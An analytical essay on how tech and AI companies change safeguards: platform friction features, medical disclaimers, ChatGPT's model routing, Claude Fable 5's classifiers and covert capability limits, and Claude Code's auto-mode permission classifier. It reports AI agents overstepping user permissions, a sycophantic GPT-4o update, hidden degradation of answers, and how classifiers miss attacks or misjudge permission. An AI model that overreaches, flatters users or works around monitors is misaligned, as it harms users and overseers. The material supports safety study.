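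Volichenko also testified that Instagram had considered turning the reminder on by default but rejected the idea because it expected the change to hurt its core metrics. Under cross-examination, he agreed that the tiny share still amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers and that the company's statements about the feature were accurate. Another former employee, Arturo Béjar, called the feature "designed to fail" and compared it to an airbag that drivers have to turn on for every trip, according to Fortune (2026). Both men were witnesses for the states, but Mosseri also acknowledged that use had been in the low single digits before the default changed.

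Instagram made Take a Break the default for teenagers in September 2024, nearly three years after launching it, according to The Jerusalem Post. Meta says 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep their default restrictions. These users need a parent's consent to turn the restrictions off, so the figure reflects more than the teenagers' preferences.

The trial ended in August 2026 with a $17 billion settlement (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Minors will get a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General, and mandatory pauses, the first after 15 minutes of continuous use, according to KTVU's *See list*. A judge approved the terms the same day and gave Meta six months to make the changes (PPC Land, 2026). Meta introduced the first change in December, an option for American teenagers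 to opt out of Instagram's algorithm (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*). The daily limit will drop to one hour if competing platforms accept similar terms. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a restriction in one app "simply move to another". This is the displacement problem again, though Meta also has an obvious interest in binding its rivals to similar terms.

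### Login codes for paying customers

In February 2023, about four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced that only paying subscribers could keep receiving login codes by text message. Everyone else had about a month to switch to an authenticator app or a security key. After that, Twitter would turn off the second login step on accounts that still relied on texts.

The users who lost text-message codes had chosen that extra login step, so friction was not the problem. Twitter said that criminals were abusing the codes, and Musk said that fraudulent text messages were costing the company $60 million a year. Codes sent by text are less secure than an app or a security key, but if that had been Twitter's main concern, it would have been strange to keep them for paying subscribers.

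About three-quarters of the accounts with a second factor used text messages in late 2021, according to Twitter's last published figures. Only 2.6% of active accounts had any second factor, so the decision affected roughly 2% of active accounts. People who moved to an app became better protected, while those who did nothing were left with only a password. Twitter has not published how many people were in each group.

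### Friction that lasted

WhatsApp has kept its limits on forwarding. In 2018, after mobs in India killed people over rumours that had spread partly through the service, WhatsApp stopped users there from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once, and it extended the limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, it limited messages that had already been through a long chain of forwards to one chat at a time. WhatsApp reported that the number of these messages then fell by 70%, but it didn't publish the comparison behind the figure. Users can still forward a message as often as they like, one chat after another.

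Most people rarely want to send the same message to more than five chats, so few ever reach the limit. WhatsApp didn't sell advertising in chats, so it earned little from forwarding, and the lost profit R in the company rule was small. The expected penalty F was substantial because WhatsApp was under pressure from the Indian government.

Apple's tracking prompt has lasted for a different reason. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. Apple enforces this for every app, so app makers can't compete by dropping the question, and most of the cost falls on companies that sell targeted advertising. Meta estimated its loss at about $10 billion for 2022. According to APH Networks' *Instagram Quietly Increases Minimum Daily Time Limit to 30 Minutes*, Meta also blamed Apple's privacy changes for the weak results that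 came just before Instagram raised its minimum daily time limit. Apple has an advertising business too, and in 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million over how it had implemented the prompt.

The tracking prompt also suits users better than most prompts. It appears once per app, users can answer it without technical knowledge, and they usually lose nothing by refusing. By contrast, quote-by-default added a step to every retweet, and the interlock added one to every trip.

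But a safeguard can last a long time without being useful. The seat-belt chime outlasted the interlock by decades because it was too weak for anyone to campaign against.

### Failure or cost

| Measure | Did it affect its target? | What counted against it | Likelier reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Yes, strongly at first | Public anger | Cost to users |
| Vista's prompts | Yes for software makers, little sign of it for users | Annoyance and habitual approval | Partial failure |
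| Twitter's quote-by-default | Less sharing, but no better comments | 20% less sharing | Both |
| Twitter's trends rule | Fewer reports of abuse | Fewer trends to show | Cost to engagement |
| Instagram's short limits | Unknown | Possibly time spent on the app | Unknown |
| Twitter's free text codes | Yes, for the few who used them | Cost of messages | Cost to the company |

None of these companies removed a safeguard simply because it found that the safeguard did nothing. Twitter came closest when it reversed its pause on recommendations after finding no effect on misinformation, but the pause had also made it harder for people to find new accounts. Weak results and inconvenience to users tend to go together, because friction that achieves little still annoys people, and a company looking for a reason to remove it can truthfully cite the weak results.

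The table also contains no company that voluntarily kept a costly, effective measure. Such companies probably exist, but journalists rarely report on a prompt that a company leaves in place.

### Removals nobody announced

The best-documented removals are those that a legislature debated, that a company explained or that a court forced a company to disclose. Unannounced removals are harder to count. Suppose a company removes ten safeguards with an announcement and 40 without one, and outsiders notice a quarter of the unannounced removals. The public record would then contain ten of each, and it would look as though the company announced half of its removals when it announced a fifth.

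Outsiders are more likely to notice changes to some safeguards than to others. Anyone who opened Instagram's settings could see that the ten-minute option was gone, but nobody outside the company can see a changed ranking weight. Public archives help only with changes that companies put in writing. The Open Terms Archive, which records changes to platforms' terms, has several entries for Instagram on 20 February 2022, two days before the press reported the new minimum. They cover matters such as notice of removed content rather than the new minimum, because a company can shorten a menu without changing its terms.

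Decisions never to introduce a safeguard leave even less evidence. Instagram rejected a default break reminder, and the public learned of this only because states sued and a former employee testified under subpoena. That employee also alleged that Instagram routinely marked documents as legally privileged to keep them from public view. This is one person's sworn account, not a court finding.

The known cases therefore show only the minimum number of removals and are a poor guide to the typical removal. Where outsiders can't observe a safeguard, we should expect companies to weaken it more often than the record suggests. Research can fill some of the gap. Ershov and Morales could measure Twitter's change because tweets were public and the date was known, but Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023.

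## How AI companies changed the warnings, refusals and model switches users see

A chatbot's warnings are often part of its answers, so a company can drop them by releasing a new model, without removing a setting or announcing the change. Outsiders can detect the change while the older models remain available by asking each model the same questions and comparing the answers.

### Medical disclaimers

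In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) examined how safety messages in AI models' medical answers changed over time. They compiled 500 questions from common patient searches, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. They also asked the models to interpret 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions. In spring 2025, they submitted every item three times to each model they tested from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, all released between 2022 and 2025. They gave DeepSeek's models only the written questions.

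An answer counted only if it contained an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count, although many patients would find it more useful. The results for written questions were:

| Models released in | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (the only one tested) |
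| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5%, and others |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

The rate for OpenAI's models declined clearly, from 26.3% to zero. The averages across companies are less reliable because they depend on which models came out in a given year. Gemini 1.5 Flash alone probably accounts for most of the 2024 average.

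The dates are when each model was released. Sharma and colleagues tested all the models in 2025, through the interface that programmers use. Someone who used the ChatGPT website in 2022 may have seen something different, because a company can give its chatbot extra instructions or place a notice beside the answer.

For images, the researchers report that the average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure conflicts with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. Disclaimers did nearly disappear from the other three companies' models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added them only to 3.1% of skin images.

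The decline in disclaimers has at least three possible causes. Companies may have decided that disclaimers were unnecessary, or training may have removed them as a side effect, for example if the people who rate answers prefer shorter ones. The models may also have become accurate enough to need fewer warnings. Across the image tests, more accurate models added fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), though the link was not statistically significant for chest X-rays or skin images alone. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides accuracy, so the correlation can't show that accuracy was the cause.

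Across the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% to 1.7% and then to zero. Diagnostic accuracy probably didn't improve enough in six months to explain this drop, so a change in training or instructions seems more likely. Sharma and colleagues couldn't test this because the companies don't publish how they build these features.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the model's behaviour did not change when the company revised its usage policies in October 2025, and Karan Singhal, who led its medical AI work, said ChatGPT was never meant to replace expert advice. These statements don't explain the earlier decline. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) points out that the policies carry a disclaimer about legal advice while ChatGPT still drafts contracts on request. The disclaimer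 may protect the company, but few users will see it.

How much protection patients lost is less clear. The old disclaimers were badly targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo added them to 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 13.7% of answers about emergencies and 0.3% of answers about medication safety, where a mistake could quickly do harm. Models did add disclaimers significantly more often to images that showed signs of serious disease. Nobody in this study read the answers as a patient would, so it doesn't show whether disclaimers changed what people did.

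Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to the seriousness of the case. The experiments on repeated warnings suggest that these two recommendations conflict. Gemini 1.5 Flash put a disclaimer on 99% of its answers about test results, and anyone who asked it several such questions would probably have stopped noticing the disclaimer. Warnings shown only for drug interactions and emergencies would be more likely to change what patients do.

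### ChatGPT's orange boxes

OpenAI announced the removal of another kind of warning, the orange box that ChatGPT displayed until February 2025 when a request might break the company's rules, according to Diario Digital's *OpenAI elimina advertencias naranjas en ChatGPT para mayor libertad* (2025). Nick Turley, then head of product for ChatGPT, described many of the warnings as unnecessary. Laurentia Romaniuk, who worked on the behaviour of OpenAI's models, said the change would reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI removes certain content warnings from ChatGPT*.

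ChatGPT still refused some requests after OpenAI removed the warning boxes. At about the same time, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to promise users more "intellectual freedom". The revised version still banned detailed bomb-making instructions, according to heise online's *Model Specs*.

OpenAI's warning boxes were only notices, so they could work only by making people reconsider or warning them that they were near a limit. They may also have alarmed people with innocent questions about violence or sex. OpenAI published no false positive rate for the boxes and no comparison of what users did with and without them, so we can say only that it removed a warning and kept the refusals that did more to stop misuse.

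### Stricter models for emotional conversations

Seven months later, OpenAI added a safeguard that many users disliked much more. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT so eager to please that it endorsed users' destructive emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that the company had sharply cut its safety staff over the previous year. *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) reports that in August OpenAI acknowledged the risk to vulnerable users and promised to detect crises better.

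ChatGPT's new system sent individual messages to a stricter model when the conversation turned emotional or sensitive, then switched back. This fallback took no extra effort from the user, but ChatGPT did not announce the switch. It would name the active model only if the user asked, according to a statement by Turley that Willison (2025) reproduced.

OpenAI had first described the system as a response to "acute distress". According to The Decoder, a user who examined it found that harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona also triggered the switch. Other users found similar results. These tests suggest a high false positive rate, but people annoyed enough to run them are not a random sample, and OpenAI published no rate of its own.

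Paying subscribers complained that they had chosen one model and were getting another, and they could not switch the routing off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who called the menu for choosing models "basically UI theater". *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes online communities in which people had built companions out of ChatGPT. Complaints are an especially poor guide to this safeguard's value because the people most attached to a warm, agreeable model may be at greatest risk from it, and they also have the strongest reason to protest when a stricter one answers.

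OpenAI responded to the protests with promises, but there is no documented way for users to turn off routing. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would relax its mental-health restrictions in most cases. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o, the model that many of the protesters wanted to keep, for retirement on 13 February 2026. Daily Dot's *ChatGPT retiring specific models ahead of Valentine's Day* shows an instruction, posted by a Reddit user, for GPT-4o to present the change to upset users as "positive, safe, and beneficial". Two weeks after the retirement date, OpenAI described further work on detecting distress but did not mention any way to opt out of routing.

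### Break reminders and crisis measures

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has also interrupted long sessions with a suggestion to take a break, which the user can dismiss with a click. OpenAI introduced this reminder about three weeks before the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, so it was not a response to the lawsuit. Unlike Instagram's break reminder in its first years, it was on by default, so it reached far more people. OpenAI did not include figures in its announcement on how many of them stopped chatting.

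By February 2026, a court had combined several mental-health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would file more. In its update on the cases, OpenAI also announced a trusted contact feature that lets an adult user name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. Parents who use the parental controls receive similar notices about their teenagers.

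These measures add little friction to a conversation, but users have to give up some privacy and prepare in advance. Few people use other optional safeguards, so most probably won't name a contact. The routing system is less popular, but it covers people who would never set up a safeguard themselves. Lawsuits raise the share of the harm that OpenAI expects to pay for, so under the company rule it has more reason to keep such a system even when subscribers object.

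### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, making a model from its most capable class available to everyone for the first time. Classifiers checked requests, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those that concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities. Users saw a notice each time the model switched.

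Anthropic said these fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers too cautious to release the model sooner. Most requests about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Axios that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The company expected this to become less common.

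Security specialists complained immediately. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model rejected even a request to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. One practitioner told SecurityBrief US that ordinary defensive terms caused a fallback far more often than Anthropic's "roughly 5% false-positive rate" would suggest.

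That practitioner misread the figure, which is the share of all sessions with a fallback. It can be low even if specialists see fallbacks constantly. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or security, and 90% of those trigger a fallback, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 4.6%. Most customers would hardly notice the safeguard, but a security engineer would see it almost every day.

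### Fallbacks in outside tests

Companies that test AI models got a clearer view of this unevenness, because they run fixed sets of questions. The newsletter The Batch collected their results in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*:

| What testers or Anthropic measured | Share refused or sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|
| All user sessions, according to Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% |
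| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many fields | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The effect on scores depended on how testers treated the flagged questions. Anthropic's apps passed them to Opus 4.8 automatically, but its programming interface, which most testers used, returned a refusal unless the customer had turned on this fallback. The choice made almost no difference on Vals AI's overall index, though, where Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% when each refusal counted as a failure.

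On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the same choice moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which means the classifiers had blocked at least 38% of the questions. Those were academic questions with known answers, and Opus 4.8 answered that 38% correctly when it received them. The fallback would therefore have made very little difference to a student, while outright refusals would have left more than a third of the questions unanswered.

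The weaker model was a worse substitute on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Some of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, since the switched ones were mostly scientific. The testers also had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work, because Claude Code recorded the switch there but didn't show it in the answer. A user who doesn't read logs could blame Fable 5 for an answer that Opus 4.8 wrote.

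Anthropic also required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their requests and the model's answers for 30 days, so that it could look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its official evaluation on those terms. The safeguard therefore deterred an honest customer who had nothing to do with biology or hacking.

### The hidden limits

Anthropic disclosed one more restriction on Fable 5 only in the model's 319-page system card. When someone asked for help building frontier AI models, such as setting up the infrastructure to train one, Anthropic had Fable 5 give a weaker answer without notifying the user or switching models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic wrote that the limits "will not be visible to the user" and listed methods such as modifying the prompt.

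Anthropic estimated that its covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but they still drew strong criticism. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and that the researcher Nathan Lambert found it "appalling". Ready, who builds AI components for a small travel company, explained that even a rare limit could trouble many people because a developer who got a bad answer could no longer tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden rule had taken effect.

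Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for any refusal. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction.

Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the classifier has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic warned that false positives might increase while it refined the new classifiers, so some users probably got more friction in return for knowing about the limits.

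Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about, a drawback of secrecy that the 0.03% figure doesn't measure. This restriction served Anthropic's commercial interest more directly than the others did, because the hidden limits helped to enforce terms that already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

### Suspension and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version that Anthropic offered only to approved organisations. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

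Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Days later, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions, according to The Batch's *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

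The new friction may have prevented little harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the flaw, but it named the models, so others could check its findings. Under the company rule, the change makes sense even if the classifier prevented no harm, because leaving the gap open meant losing the right to sell the product.

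### How Anthropic reduced the fallbacks

On 7 August Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulting outside experts and listing harmless uses in detail. It then produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier. After that, questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology mostly went through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

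The 85% figure measures convenience, not safety. If the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, 900 for harmless requests and 100 for risky ones, a better classifier might remove 850 harmless fallbacks and keep all 100 risky ones. A looser one might remove 800 harmless fallbacks and 50 risky ones. Both cut fallbacks by 85%, but the looser one lets through half of the risky requests the old classifier caught.

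Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research (research that could be used for good or harm), but it gave no miss rate for either version. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) uses a verb that is accurate for the number of blocked requests, but only Anthropic has the figures that would show whether it is also accurate for the dangerous ones. The description of the retraining makes it more plausible that blocks fell because the classifier improved, since a company that only wanted fewer complaints could have just changed the threshold, which is much quicker.

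Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer biology interventions and, for some users, about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The biology figure appears to repeat the August improvement, because Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards as its predecessor. Axios also quoted Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. His claim describes the threat of displacement, though his business benefits when customers use several models.

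Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Its classifiers flagged essentially all of the harmful cybersecurity requests in Anthropic's test. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but a test with almost no misses can't show whether the classifiers have become slightly worse at difficult ones.

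Anthropic also lifted a block on looking for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 will now do this, but it still won't look for them in compiled programs. The company argues that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This argument is weaker for open-source software, which anyone can read.

Its test results are a better argument. In a test on open-source projects, the model behind Fable 5.1 found vulnerabilities in 78.7% of trials, while Opus 5, which could already do this work for any customer, found them in 79.4%. Allowing Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities therefore gave attackers little that they couldn't already get. The newer model was much better at turning a vulnerability into an attack. Without safeguards, it produced working exploits in 98% of trials on a version of the Firefox browser, against 52% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 still blocks that kind of work.

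The model's own refusals, which are separate from the classifiers, became a little less reliable. With its special safeguards relaxed, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it rarely refused harmless ones. Instructions that Anthropic adds on its website improved the results. Most users would never notice the change, because they can't see that a refusal is missing.

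### Removals and refinements

A change is a refinement if the safeguard bothers fewer harmless users and still catches the harmful cases. If it stops catching them, the company has removed some of the protection, even if the feature keeps its name. To tell the two apart, outsiders need to know how often the safeguard bothered harmless users and how often it missed harmful cases, both before and after the change. Of the changes described here, only the September change to Fable's cybersecurity safeguards came with tests of both error rates.

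| Change | Best judgement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Medical disclaimers disappear, 2022–2025 | Removal, perhaps unintended | Whether patients acted on them |
| ChatGPT drops its orange boxes | Removal of a warning, with refusals kept | How often the boxes were right |
| ChatGPT routes emotional messages | Addition, probably too broad | Its error rates and its effect on users in distress |
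| Fable 5's hidden limits become visible | Redesign, with friction that users can now see | False positives afterwards |
| Fable 5 returns with a stricter classifier | Addition, of doubtful benefit | Whether it blocks any unique danger |
| Fable 5's biology fallbacks fall by 85% | Probably a refinement | Dangerous requests missed, before and after |
| Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws | Deliberate removal, probably with a small loss | Attackers' use of the permission |

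Anthropic lets biologists and security specialists who are obstructed by Fable's classifiers apply for verified access to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company has recently expanded these access programmes. Only people who need the blocked abilities have to make the effort to apply. ChatGPT's subscribers had no comparable way to show that a stricter model was wrong for them.

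## Ways to protect users with fewer interruptions

Verified access is one way to keep a safeguard while asking less of most users. In terms of the reading rule, a product can also have software do the reading (as Claude Code's auto mode does), limit the loss L when something goes wrong, prompt users only when the chance of danger p is high, or let one piece of effort count many times.

### How auto mode decides

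Anthropic describes a sequence of checks on each action that Claude proposes:

1. Claude Code lets through actions that can't change anything, such as searching files. It also allows edits to files inside the user's project, because version control, which keeps earlier copies, lets the user reverse them. Narrow rules that the user wrote still apply, but auto mode sets aside broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program.
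2. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a second AI model. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Neither a persuasive agent nor hostile text on a website can therefore argue with it directly.
3. A fast yes-or-no pass flags anything suspicious. A slower pass reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of them.
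4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running in a script with nobody to ask, it stops.

The classifier's instructions define permission narrowly. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission to make the fix.

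In March 2026, Anthropic measured both error rates using 10,000 actions from its employees' work and 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The fast pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower pass reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, adding the slower pass would prevent about 810 wrongful blocks and let through about one more dangerous action. The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

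In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### The new default and its safety record

Auto mode began as an option in March 2026. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. People who had chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once about switching. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the next week.

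Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan, for terminal sessions and the VS Code editor, from Claude Code version 2.1.283. Going by the version numbers in Soldani (2026), *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, that version came out between 26 August and 12 November. Scripts and organisations with special settings for American health data still start in Manual mode.

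Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Vorwerck wrote this for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but interruptions almost certainly became less frequent, since auto mode removes the prompts that caused most of them.

Anthropic's evidence on harm in real use is weaker. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but users had chosen their own mode, so the difference could come from the kind of work they did in each. In an invented example, the two modes are equally safe, and serious harm occurs in 15% of flagged sessions involving production systems (those that customers depend on) and 1% of the others. If 38% of the manual sessions but only 10% of the auto mode sessions involve production systems, the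 rates come out at 6.3% and 2.4%.

Some users choose when to review actions more closely. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, who switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when working on production infrastructure.

Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flagged auto mode sessions or manual approval sessions. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would have been slightly more common per session in auto mode than with manual approval. Anthropic could have settled most of these doubts by delaying the new default for a randomly chosen group of accounts and comparing that group with everyone else.

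### What outside tests found

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the first batch to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it on a second batch that Anthropic had no access to. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both batches, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

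The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had already studied, so it makes the classifier look slightly better than it is. It also applies to malicious actions, which may be easier to recognise than ordinary actions that go slightly too far. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested such borderline cases by giving Claude Code 128 maintenance requests. Many were deliberately vague, such as a request to cancel old jobs when similar ones belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (20%).

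More than a third of the actions in that experiment were file edits, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. The classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review. The researchers warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases near the limits of what the user had allowed. Anthropic has also improved the classifier since. But the result fits Anthropic's own account, in which the classifier missed actions because it misjudged how far the user's permission went.

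*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) tested auto mode and four research systems on tasks outside programming, such as updating a rent payment. The study asked each system about many actions that the task didn't need, and gave more weight to the harmful ones. By this measure, auto mode would have allowed 30% of the unneeded access, and the others between 8% and 13%. But auto mode would also bother users least, because it refused only 1.3 to 2.5% of the legitimate actions put to it, while the others refused between 5% and 40%.

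A classifier that judges a command by its text can miss the same harm as a person approving it, because the text doesn't show what code the command will run. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. The tasks ended in harm 62.7% of the time.

They then replaced the classifier's check with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, looks at what changed, and discards the changes if they go beyond the user's request. The harm rate fell to 6.9%. Caper also blocked fewer of the matching tasks in which the tool was harmless (2.0%, against 3.9% for auto mode). On a broader set of 682 tasks, the gap in harm was smaller, with 10.0% ending in harm under Caper and 14.8% under auto mode.

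Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the tasks on which it did best. They also used other companies' AI models as the agent and the classifier, so the exact rates don't apply to Claude. The reason for the difference probably does apply, because even a better model can't judge code it doesn't receive.

### An example with 10,000 actions

In the earlier example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. If a classifier catches 89% of the dangerous actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment, and wrongly blocks an assumed 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 109 actions, about 100 of them harmless. Another product might instead ask the user to approve all 10,000 actions.

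The results depend on how users respond to the prompts. They assume that a careful user spends ten seconds on each prompt and stops 90% of the dangerous actions shown. They also assume that a hasty user spends one second and does as badly as Anthropic's paid testers, who rejected 13.6% of all dangerous commands and about 15% of those the classifier blocked.

| Design | Prompts | Reading time | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 10 |
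|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action, careful user | 10,000 | 28 hours | 9.0 |
| Prompt for every action, hasty user | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Classifier blocks, agent finds another way | 0 | None | 8.9 |
| Classifier flags, careful user decides | 109 | 18 minutes | 8.0 |
| Classifier flags, hasty user decides | 109 | 2 minutes | 1.3 |

The classifier does nearly as well as 28 hours of careful reading, but letting a hasty user make the final decision on each block removes almost all of that benefit. This is a good reason for auto mode to send a blocked action back to the agent first and involve the user only after repeated blocks.

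But the user who gets 109 prompts has more reason to read them, because about one in 12 flags a dangerous action, compared with one in 1,000 when every action triggers a prompt. If each prompt takes ten seconds to read, reading them all saves time overall when the harm would take more than about two minutes to repair. With a prompt for every action, that threshold is nearly three hours. Browser users heeded malware warnings, which were usually accurate, far more often than certificate warnings, which were usually mistaken. This suggests that people respond to such a difference.

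The classifier's numbers depend on the kind of work. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured, it would block 40 harmless actions instead of 100. If all ten dangerous actions were close calls like those in Ji and colleagues' test, and the classifier did no better than auto mode did there, it would stop only about two of them and block about 2,000 harmless actions.

Counting blocks per session also has a limit. At the example's rate of 109 blocks per 10,000 actions, a single long session would reach its twentieth block after about 1,800 actions, even if nothing unusual had happened.

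### Confining the agent

Sandboxing confines software to part of a computer, so a mistake or an attack can't spread to the rest. The operating system enforces the limits whatever the agent tries to do. This reduces L in the reading rule, so a prompt about an action that can do little damage isn't worth showing.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs limits on both files and network connections. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read. It could also remove that limit by altering the system around it if its file access were unrestricted. Claude asks for permission only when a command needs something outside these limits.

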